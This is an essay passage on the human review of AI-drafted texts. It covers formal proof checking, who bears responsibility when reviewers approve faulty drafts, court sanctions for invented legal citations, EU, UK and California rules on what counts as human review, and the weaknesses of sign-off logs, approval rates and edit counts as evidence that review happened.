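Checking takes the least effort where a program can determine whether something is correct. In a formal language such as Lean, an AI system can write a mathematical proof, or a proof that a piece of software meets its specification, in enough detail for a small program to check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the expert does not need to read it, even if it runs to thousands of lines. In the argument about overload, Naito explicitly excludes fields where a formal check can establish correctness.

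The expert still has to check what the AI system proved by reading the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any assumptions, and deciding whether they express what people wanted to know. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts waiting patients by urgency, and the specification requires only that the patients in the output appear in order of urgency. A program that returns an empty list would satisfy that specification, and the proof would be correct even though the program had dropped every patient.

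The specification can therefore still have an omission, but the expert has to look for it in a few lines instead of the whole program. Anyone who knows how the waiting list works could notice that the specification doesn't require every patient to be on it. The expert also has to check the assumptions. For example, a proof that a program never recommends more than the maximum dose for a patient's weight does not show that a nurse entered the right weight.

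Most expert writing has no such specification, because nobody can formally define what makes a good reply to a worried patient. Software can still check parts of it, such as whether a cited case exists, an appointment matches the calendar or a daily dose is below the listed maximum. But a lawyer still has to judge whether the case supports the argument, and a doctor has to judge whether the patient should take the drug at all.

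## Responsibility and the power to reject

If a patient is harmed because a doctor approved a faulty reply, the doctor is the obvious person to hold responsible. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. The doctor approved the draft voluntarily.
2. The doctor could have found the error.
3. The doctor could have stopped or corrected the draft before the patient received it.
4. Anyone who voluntarily approves a draft is responsible for the errors in it that they could have found and stopped.

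It follows that the doctor is responsible for the error. The first three premises are close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility. In some workplaces, at least one of these premises is false.

| Situation | What the reviewer lacks | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's manager penalises every rejected draft | A free choice | The manager |
| A doctor cannot open the patient's medication list | The means to find the error | The hospital or its software supplier |
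| An editor reports an error but cannot halt publication | The power to stop the draft | The publisher |
| A lawyer files an invented case without looking it up | Nothing | – |

An approval can be more or less voluntary. A doctor who skims sixty drafts because her manager questions every delay could refuse to rush, though it would do her career some harm. That pressure shifts some of the blame from her to the manager, but it would hardly excuse her for knowingly sending a patient a lethal dose.

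"Could have found" is ambiguous. With an hour for each reply, a doctor could find nearly every error, but no hospital allows that much time. The premise is plausible only if it means that she could have found the error with reasonable effort, and what is reasonable depends partly on the time and information her employer provides. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, describes a case in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers found 39 discrepancies, but only by obtaining an independent transcript. A careful reader with only the filed version would probably have missed most of them.

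Even when all four premises are true, they don't imply that the reviewer alone is responsible. A hospital that bought a poor tool and a doctor who approved its drafts without reading them can both be to blame.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system, to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person protects the system's reputation.

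One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full, and they thought there was too much water. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. The operators had the power to prevent the damage but lacked the information they needed to use it well.

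The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a less clear case. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. The pilots had enough information to recover with a standard manoeuvre. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and the controls did not show either pilot what the other was doing. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of this type because of icing, but this plane still had the old ones. It seems fair to blame the pilots only in part.

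Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a publicised accident. Similarly, a hospital that learns of a harmful reply will find out within minutes which doctor approved it, but may take months to learn how often the tool makes that mistake.

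Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. The idea does not fit every reviewer who gets blamed. It fits a doctor who has one minute per draft and no access to the record, but it fits poorly for a lawyer who chose the tool, had days to prepare and could have looked up the case in a few minutes.

### How responsible people feel without a real choice

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when a system makes the choice for them. The 274 online participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone. In every video the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

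In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than those in any other group. The effect was large, with group membership accounting for about 36 percent of the variation in ranked answers (H = 98.87, p < 0.001). Participants with two available actions did not differ significantly from those with six. The number of available actions did not affect how responsible participants held the developer.

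Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, yet people with two or more options felt more responsible for it. Their sense of responsibility depended on whether they seemed to have a choice, not on whether they had control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer choices that make no difference. A hospital could likewise make doctors feel responsible by giving them a "discard" button without the time to use it.

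The group with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI had removed the wrong options. Leaving two options instead of six did not measurably improve accuracy. In this task, performance improved only when people had nothing left to decide, which makes it hard to justify human oversight on safety grounds. The participants were not experts and no real drone was at risk, so professionals may react differently. The study also measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were.

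### Authority in practice

A reviewer who has the right to reject a draft also needs time to use it. An article on Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, gives the example of a reviewer who may reject any output but has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day. With 300 items in an eight-hour day, that reviewer has 96 seconds for each. At four words a second, this is enough to read about 380 words once, with no time left to open another document. An organisation can do this calculation before it assigns the work.

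Even when reviewers are allowed to reject drafts, targets and paperwork can discourage them from doing so. Suppose 30 of a reviewer's 300 drafts are wrong, approval takes one click, and each rejection requires a five-minute form. A conscientious reviewer who rejects all 30 spends two and a half hours on forms, misses the target, and looks slower than a colleague who meets it by approving everything. The organisation could avoid this by shortening the form or counting a justified rejection as completed work.

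An expert's responsibility also depends on when the review happens. An expert who first sees messages after patients have received them can be responsible for correcting errors promptly, but not for letting the errors reach patients.

Finally, the expert has to approve the exact text that goes out. When CataractBot merges a doctor's correction into its answer, for example, the patient receives a final text that no doctor has approved.

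### The lawyer who filed the wrong draft

A Florida lawyer had a similar problem in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026). He asked Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to review an order that cancelled a default (a formal record that a party failed to respond to a lawsuit). His petition claimed that the court had often granted such reviews, but it cited a case that did not exist and real cases that did not support the claim. The court dismissed the petition on 30 June and ordered him to explain why it should not sanction him.

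The lawyer replied that he normally uses AI software to research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so this time and had removed the false citations, but had picked up the wrong version while making final edits and filed the AI's original draft. He enclosed the version he had meant to file and promised to confirm in future that he was submitting the right one.

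The court did not decide whether this was true. It held that filing the wrong draft did not excuse his failure to verify the citations in the document he filed, and on 12 August it referred him to the Florida Bar, which disciplines lawyers.

Hopkins sees the case as a failure of version control and recommends tying each approval to a specific version. Software can do this by computing a short code from the approved text and blocking the release of any text with a different code. That would have stopped the invented citations, if the lawyer's account is accurate.

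But it would not have saved the petition. The judges also read the version the lawyer said he had meant to file, and found that it left out all the controlling law. Florida courts have held since at least 1979 that they cannot hear this kind of petition. On the lawyer's own account, his review removed the errors in what the draft said but missed an omission that defeated the whole filing. The court considered this a breach of the duty of competence, because any competent research, with or without AI, should have turned up those decisions. For this court, what a reviewer "could have found" includes whatever competent research would reveal, even if nothing in the draft points to it.

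The argument for holding the lawyer responsible applies here, although he says he never meant to approve that text. He filed it himself, and he could have opened the document first and held it back. He would have a better excuse if faulty filing software had swapped the documents after he approved the right one.

Judges can make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court order in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision and statements by fictitious people. The court said a law clerk had used an AI tool and the original draft should never have entered the record, but it called the errors "clerical". In October 2026, an appeals court threw out the resulting injunction and moved the case to another judge.

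### How courts treat invented citations

In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited invented cases and then given evasive answers when the court asked about them. A Florida appeals court referred to that decision in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2026), when it sanctioned another lawyer for "rampant" use of invented citations.

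The American Bar Association's standard for verification concerns how carefully a lawyer checks, while Florida's concerns whether the citations are right. According to Williams, the American Bar Association expects lawyers to check as much as the tool and task require, and accepts less checking if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. The Florida Supreme Court (2026), in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, instead made signers vouch that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A Florida lawyer who checks carefully but misses a citation error has still signed a false statement, although the court can consider that care when it chooses a sanction.

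Typical sanctions combine a modest fine with training or a report to the profession's regulator. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases. It includes a California lawyer who in 2024 had to pay $2,500 and notify the state bar. California Courts Newsroom's *'Worst Example of Misconduct'* reported in June 2026 that an appeals court had upheld $6,000 in sanctions against a law firm's attorneys. The law firm Ropes & Gray's list of court orders includes a Florida lawyer who had to take an ethics class and send the order to his client's chief executive. Some courts impose no sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that only reprimanded a lawyer, over the objection of a judge who pointed to sanctions in similar cases.

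Supervising lawyers generally cannot pass the blame to a junior. In a 2025 case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer admitted that his law clerk had used AI and had not verified the citations. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and ordered him to take a course. Under the argument, this penalty is fair because he could have checked the citations himself or asked how the clerk had found them.

Responsibility is harder to divide when several lawyers work on the same brief. Ehrlich (2025), in *AI in the courts*, describes a brief that began as an undisclosed AI draft. A special master, appointed by the court to handle part of the case, could not find two of the cited decisions and wrote to the lawyers. They removed those two but left the other false citations in. He concluded that the lawyers had "collectively" acted in a way tantamount to bad faith. A finding against the group stops each lawyer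 from escaping blame by pointing to the others, but it may be unfair to someone who had good reason to think a colleague had checked the citations.

Failing to notice invented citations can also count against the opposing lawyer. A California appeals court refused to award a lawyer any of the sanctions against his opponent because he had not noticed the invented citations either, according to Daily Journal's *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations*. He said he had been too busy writing his own briefs to check.

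### Whether strict liability makes reviewers read

On the opposing view, courts should hold whoever signed fully responsible, however little time or information that person had, because nobody else can see whether the signer read the draft, and only the prospect of a penalty will make people read. If courts accepted excuses, every careless reviewer would offer one. Florida judge Johnathan Lott expects sanctions to work on lawyers because they appear in court repeatedly. "Sanction them, and they will learn from it," he wrote in a 2026 opinion quoted in EIN Presswire's *South Florida Courts Try to Stay Ahead of the ‘Marvel’ and ‘Plague’*.

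In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who bears only a small part of the harm from a missed error checks too little, and a penalty can correct this. Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes two hours, and the lawyer values those two hours at $600. If the lawyer cares only about money, a $2,500 fine makes checking worthwhile only if skipping it carries more than a 24 percent chance of the fine (600/2,500). If the penalty is a suspension that would cost the lawyer $100,000, any chance above 0.6 percent is enough. Referrals to the Bar may therefore deter lawyers much more than the usual fines do.

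But a penalty influences only people who think they might face it. A lawyer who is sure that a tool never invents cases will not check its citations, however large the fine. The lawyers in Ehrlich's example had a direct warning from the special master and still did not check the rest of their brief. Liu and colleagues report that people who represent themselves are often unaware that AI can invent cases, and that they lack access to commercial legal databases. Lott concedes that sanctions work less well on them, since most cannot pay a fine and none belong to the Bar.

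The number of cases has risen steeply despite the sanctions. Charlotin's database listed 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025). By October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). Williams gives a higher count of more than 2,293. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October 2026.

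Many more people now use AI to write legal documents, so these totals don't show that sanctions have failed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 cases in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. That is a rate of about 1,600 a year, at least 70 percent higher than in 2025, which had at most 939 cases. Williams cites surveys in which 26 percent of legal professionals used generative AI in 2025 and about 40 percent of organisations did in 2026, an increase of roughly half. The surveys may not measure quite the same thing, but growth in use could explain much of the growth in cases.

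The database has other limits as a measure of deterrence. Charlotin generally includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the count also rises when judges look harder. The count includes filings by people without lawyers, and it misses the citations that a worried lawyer checked and deleted. To test Lott's prediction, researchers would need the share of lawyers' AI-assisted filings that contain invented citations, before and after a court toughened its sanctions. The counts show no sign that sanctions have reduced the problem, but without that share they can't rule it out. Liu and colleagues report that courts have found earlier, lighter penalties insufficient and moved to heavier ones.

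### What the organisation and the developer should bear

If signers are strictly liable, the organisation and the developer bear little direct liability. A law firm may lose clients or choose to pay its lawyer's fine, and a developer owes the lawyer only what it promised in the contract. Similarly, *Cannabis Co. Can't Shift Atty AI Sanctions To Rival Company* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in Florida refused to make a medical marijuana company liable for sanctions against its in-house lawyer, who had misused AI. A rival had argued that the lawyer had avoided monetary sanctions for filing errors before and was likely to do so again. Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse* describes a judge in what appears to be the same dispute warning the company's in-house lawyer against continued misuse of chatbots.

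This approach gives the organisation too little reason to change working conditions. A hospital saves money on every draft by giving doctors 96 seconds to review it. If doctors bear the whole cost of an error they miss, the hospital has no financial reason to allow more time.

If responsibility instead follows control, the organisation bears more of it when the reviewer has less time, information and freedom to reject. An organisation can hold responsibility in its own name, as EU law recognises for editorial responsibility over published text. The hospital would bear most of the blame for an error that no doctor could reasonably have found in 96 seconds, but if a doctor had ten minutes to spare and approved the draft without reading it, most of the blame would fall on the doctor.

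Strict liability seems defensible for invented citations, because lawyers can easily look up a case and usually control their own filings. It is much harder to defend for doctors' replies from a hospital inbox. The hospital could instead be liable to the patient for any harmful reply, and hold the doctor responsible only if it can show that she had the record, enough time and a real option to reject. This would keep pressure on doctors to read carefully and give the hospital a reason to make that possible.

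The developer's share of responsibility should depend on what it knew, what it told its customers and which errors those customers could be expected to catch. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. A lawyer who believed such marketing should still have checked the output, but the developer helped cause the mistake. Williams argues more generally that courts have "misallocated" the job of evaluating AI tools to the lawyers, legal aid clinics and judges who are least able to do it. A developer can test a tool once for all its customers and can use software to check that each cited case exists before anyone sees the draft.

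Developers are most responsible when the user is not an expert, since there may be no qualified reviewer to catch the error. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. A developer's defense that a general chatbot is not a legal product and warns users about mistakes is weaker if the chatbot readily writes a complete court filing on request. The law is unsettled. The reading list in the State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials* includes a March 2026 Stanford article that treats *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* as a product liability case, the kind that concerns a manufacturer's responsibility for a defective product.

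## What the law counts as human review

Courts usually examine an expert's review only after an error has come to light, but in the EU, review can have legal consequences before anyone finds one. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI generated or altered a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This requirement does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

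Review therefore takes the place of a label. Someone who reads an unlabelled article about a vaccine cannot tell whether a journalist wrote it or only checked what an AI system wrote. The reader loses little if the check was substantive, but a nominal check leaves them with neither a label nor a real review. It therefore matters a lot what the law accepts as review.

### Which texts need a label

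The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains guidelines for applying the rule. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow them.

Under the guidelines, a text is published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Private correspondence does not count, including professional correspondence. The AI-drafted reply to the patient with nausea therefore needs no label, whether or not the doctor reads it. If the hospital put an AI-written page about nausea in pregnancy on its website, the rule would apply, because public health is a matter of public interest. The rule does not cover a consultant's advice to a client or an AI-written fantasy novel.

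The duty to label falls on the organisation that uses the AI system, so a newspaper has to comply rather than its individual reporters. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will handle most enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

### The Commission's definition of review

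The definitions of review in the European Commission's July 2026 draft guidelines are probably the ones that now apply. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for translations. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The wait was for translation, not redrafting, and the Commission's answers to common questions define review in the same words as the July text.

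In paragraph 134 of the July text, the European Commission defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include checking the facts. The same paragraph defines editorial control as control exercised in practice by a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief. That entity must have the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of the facts and the trustworthiness of the sources.

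Either human review or editorial control is enough, but only the definition of editorial control mentions the power to reject. Suppose a hospital asks a pharmacist to check an AI-written web page on drug doses. The pharmacist reports a wrong dose, and the web team publishes the page anyway. On a literal reading of the rule, the page has undergone human review, although the pharmacist lacked causal power, one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. A regulator could reasonably refuse the exception, but would have to argue from the rule's purpose, since a check that the publisher ignores does not help readers.

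The fact-checking minimum is also better suited to catching false statements than omissions. A reviewer can confirm every statement on a page about paracetamol without noticing that it omits the maximum dose. A reviewer with relevant knowledge should be more likely to notice the gap, but the guidelines do not expressly require reviewers to look for omissions.

Paragraph 135 lists checks that are not enough: correcting spelling or grammar, automated review, merely having an editorial policy, and cursory approval without engaging with the substance. An expert who edits only style, however heavily, would fail this test, as would one who approves a long paragraph after three seconds. A second AI model may help an editor by screening drafts, but it cannot replace the editor's own review.

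Under paragraph 136, the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the review. Suppose an editor approves a 900-word article on a new tax, and software then shortens it to 300 words for the newspaper's app. The short version needs a label even if the long one did not. A fresh review should restore the exception, since an editor would then have examined the text that readers see, although the guidelines do not say this explicitly. The Florida lawyer described the same mismatch between reviewed and released text when he said he had filed the wrong version.

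Finally, someone must hold editorial responsibility, which paragraph 138 defines as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. The responsible party can be an individual, an editorial board or a publishing company, and readers must be able to find its contact details easily. Review is still required, so a publisher that accepts liability for everything on its website but reads none of it must still label its AI-generated articles.

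### Applying the test

Suppose a reporter writes a story about a town council, then checks an AI-generated summary of it before the newspaper publishes both. The rule covers the summary because it informs the public about local politics. But the summary probably needs no label, because the reporter knows the subject and can compare the substance of the summary with the story, and the newspaper holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission gives a similar example, in which an editor-in-chief controls the summary.

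It is less clear whether this reporter has checked the facts, since comparing the summary with the story will not reveal a mistake in the story. It seems reasonable to count the fact-checking already done for the story, since the newspaper would otherwise have to research everything twice. The speed of the check is a harder problem, because at Bergens Tidende it can take only a few seconds. That may be enough for a reporter who knows the story and has two sentences to read, but an outsider could hardly distinguish it from the cursory approval that paragraph 135 rules out.

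The guidelines list an article that one AI system writes, another edits and a person checks only for grammar among the cases that do not count as human review. A very accurate editing system does not change this, because the label is not a judgement of quality. *Labelling deep fakes and AI-generated and manipulated published text* (2026), the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers publishers, states that the purpose of disclosure is to inform people about the role of AI, not about whether they can trust the content.

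A machine translation of a human-written article qualifies for the exception if a person reviews the translation. The guidelines do not specify which languages the reviewer must know. Someone who reads only the translation can improve its style, but cannot tell whether "may cause cancer" in the original has become "causes cancer". A review of substance therefore seems to require someone who can read both texts. Even such a reviewer would leave some errors in place, as the experiment with professional translators showed, but the review would presumably still count because the test concerns how the reviewer examined the text, not whether they found the errors.

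The guidelines also exempt an AI-generated sustainability report on a listed company's website if professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, have reviewed it. A compliance officer may know which figures the company must report but not whether a particular factory's emissions figure is right. To meet the fact-checking minimum, the officer would need the underlying data or a colleague who has it. If the communications team only adjusted the tone, the company would have to label the report.

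The least demanding example is a public safety warning that an AI system generates and a public official approves before it goes out. The example mentions only approval, but given paragraph 134, it must mean that the official at least checks the facts, for instance by comparing a flood warning with the latest forecast. This check takes little time, which matters when a delay could lead to deaths.

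### What publishers have to document

The code of practice gives organisations a way to show that they comply. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that independent experts wrote the code and the Commission published it on 10 June. By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the section for those that use AI systems, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include several news publishers, such as Delfi and 15min in Lithuania.

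Signatories that want to use the exception for reviewed text must have a policy. It must include at least the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the organisational measures and staff used to make sure review happens before publication. The policy can be proportionate to the organisation's size. Signatories may record more about how they reviewed a text or what the AI system contributed, but *Labelling deep fakes and AI-generated and manipulated published text* expressly does not require them to document individual reviews.

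Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Organisations that do not sign must show another way that they comply, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

Newspapers, broadcasters and other media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. This protects editorial independence and avoids a second layer of rules for an industry that has long had editors. But those procedures were developed for text by human reporters. An editor can usually assume that a reporter spoke to the people quoted, and can ask the reporter about anything that seems odd. An AI draft has no reporter who did the interviews or can answer questions. A newspaper that gives both kinds of text the same quick read therefore checks the AI draft less thoroughly overall, because the reporter's own work was part of the procedure.

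### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act governs the design of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants and systems that help judges research the law. Ordinary tools for drafting letters or news articles are usually not classed as high-risk.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

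Most of this list matches two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Understanding and interpretation give overseers epistemic access, and being able to override and stop the system gives them causal power. The list omits workload and the targets overseers must meet, although Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

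Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since Virk and Liu's participants missed critical flaws despite repeated warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly rather than only require awareness of it. In their view, the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both developers and the organisations using their systems be accountable for the result.

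Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, which helps keep the second check independent of the first. The Act allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities where the law considers two checks disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

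The same amendment rewrote a lighter duty that does cover ordinary drafting tools. Organisations must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could meet this duty with a short course for its doctors, even if the course did not help them catch errors.

### Decisions about individuals

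Data protection law has its own test of human involvement, for decisions rather than texts. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR allows such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when the person explicitly consents.

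Most drafts do not involve a decision about a person, but some do. For example, an AI system might assess claims for disability benefit and draft refusal letters for an official to sign. A person has taken part in the decision if the official weighs the evidence and could grant the claim, but the decision is still solely automated if the official signs every letter unread. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Plainstamp's *EU GDPR Article 22* summarises the guidelines as saying that rubber-stamping an AI system's recommendation is not enough.

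Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than EU law does, but sets stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must still tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

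The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) definitions of "meaningful" and "effective" oversight are relevant to this test. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes both as central concepts under Article 22 in the EU and Britain, but notes that the EDPS report is not legally binding.

A review can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an official reads a benefit letter, confirms that it correctly states the system's reasons, and corrects a wrong date. The official has examined the substance of the text, but if they had no power to grant the claim, there was still no meaningful human involvement in the decision.

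### Police reports in California

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has applied to official police reports written wholly or partly with AI. Police agencies must require the officer to disclose the use of AI in the report and name the program. The officer must also sign the report to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI system and which recordings it drew on.

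In the EU, a publisher that reviews a text can omit the label, while in California, the officer has to both review the report and label it. A defence lawyer therefore learns that AI helped write the report, however carefully the officer checked it. By signing, the officer also vouches that the content is right, not just that they checked it carefully, as under Florida's rule on legal citations.

An officer who attended an arrest is in some ways well placed to review the draft, and can notice, for example, that it leaves out a witness. But if the draft describes a suspect as aggressive, the officer may start to remember the suspect that way, and there may be no independent account to correct the draft or the officer's memory. Writing brief notes before opening the draft would give the officer something to compare it with.

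The rules differ in what they govern and in what follows from adequate review.

| Rule | What it governs | What a person must do or be able to do | What adequate review changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Published text on matters of public interest | Examine the substance or exercise editorial control | The publisher can omit the label, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
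| AI Act, Article 14 | The design of high-risk AI systems | Understand, override and stop the system | Nothing, since the design duty applies in any case |
| GDPR and the UK's 2025 Act | Significant decisions about individuals | Take a meaningful part in the decision | The decision is no longer solely automated |
| California's SB 524 | Police reports written with AI | Review the report and vouch for its facts | The officer can sign, but the disclosure stays |

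### Whether such tests reward paperwork

A publisher can quickly write a review policy without following it. A news site could name a responsible editor, describe a team of reviewers and publish an email address, while the team approves every article unread. Because the code of practice does not require a record of each review, a regulator might be unable to tell this site from a careful one. A small publisher that checks every fact but has no written procedure could even look worse. Langer, Lazar and Baum's warning about checklists also applies here.

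However, paperwork alone does not satisfy the rule. Paragraph 135 expressly provides that having an editorial policy is not enough, so a regulator who learns that articles were published unread can find a breach even if the documents are perfect. Requiring a form for each article would not solve the problem, because reviewers could fill it in without paying attention, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs, and would have less time to read.

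Some paperwork can also expose nominal review. The code requires an overview of the staff a publisher assigns to review content. If a site publishes 300 long AI-written articles a day and lists one reviewer, a regulator can tell that nobody could have checked the facts in all of them.

The objection is therefore stronger against lax enforcement than against the definition of review. A regulator who reads only the policy will favour the publisher with the best-written one. A more demanding regulator could pick ten published articles and ask the responsible editor how the reviewers had verified the main figures in each. A publisher that had checked the figures should be able to give a source for most of them, even without a form for every article.

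## How to tell whether review is working

An organisation can judge its reviewers from records of their work or by testing them. Records are easy to get because software collects them anyway, but most show only that someone was at the screen. Tests take more effort and carry some risk, but they can show how many errors reviewers miss.

### Sign-off records

Draft One, a tool from the American company Axon, drafts police reports from body camera audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers must type their name below a statement before submitting the report or copying the full draft into another system. In the default statement, the officer affirms that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and are willing to testify to its accuracy. The log stores the signature and the full text of the statement.

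This record shows who took responsibility and when, but an officer can type a name without reading anything. The article on Mondaq distinguishes stated controls, such as a policy that someone must review each draft, from the working arrangements that make review possible and the evidence that review happened. An approval record may not show what the reviewer could see, whether they evaluated the draft independently or why they accepted it.

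Logs are more useful when they also record what people tried to do. Police departments can block Draft One for certain cases, such as felonies. The log includes the details an officer entered with each request, so a supervisor can see when an officer was refused a draft, changed the type of incident, and then got one.

Checking access settings can also reveal a weak review. In Axon's system, people in a newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts, but they cannot watch recordings unless an administrator grants permission. A reviewer without that permission cannot catch an error that only the video would reveal.

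### Approval rates

Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. A reviewer who catches eight of them and never stops a sound draft will approve 992, or 99.2 percent. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will approve 100 percent. Their approval rates differ by less than one point, even though the first reviewer prevents eight errors and the second prevents none.

With fewer drafts, the two may look identical. The careful reviewer has a 45 percent chance of approving 100 drafts in a row (0.992^100), because few or none of them are wrong. The approval rate also doesn't show which drafts the reviewer rejected. Someone who rejects eight drafts in 1,000 at random has the same 99.2 percent approval rate, but will usually catch none of the ten errors.

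An extreme approval rate over a long period can indicate careless review. If an audit shows that about 1 percent of drafts are wrong, the careful reviewer would approve 1,000 in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, so an organisation has good reason to look into the work of a reviewer who has done so. Without the audit, it cannot tell whether the reviewer is careless or the tool has improved. The same ambiguity affects the LearnLM trial, in which tutors sent about three quarters of the drafts unchanged.

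### Amount edited

How much a reviewer edits depends on how much was wrong with the draft, how much of it the reviewer noticed and how the reviewer likes to write. Suppose reviewers correct a fact in 8 percent of drafts. The tool may be wrong in 8 percent of drafts with reviewers catching every error, or wrong in 40 percent with reviewers catching one in five.

Axon uses edits to judge both how accurate drafts are and whether officers have read them. Axon (2025) describes comparing drafts with the submitted reports to measure the drafts' accuracy, so making few edits counts as a good sign. But Draft One also has an optional setting that requires officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the words, which makes a lack of edits a sign that the officer hasn't read the draft. A department can either block reports that fall short or only show the officer a warning.

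The second use is easy to satisfy without checking anything. At the 10 percent setting, an officer with a 400-word draft has to change 40 words. Deleting or moving words counts, and so does filling in the placeholders that Draft One leaves where the recording lacked some detail. An officer could fill in a few placeholders, move a sentence and meet the requirement without checking any of the AI's claims. Correcting "left hand" to "right hand" could matter in court, but it changes only one word.

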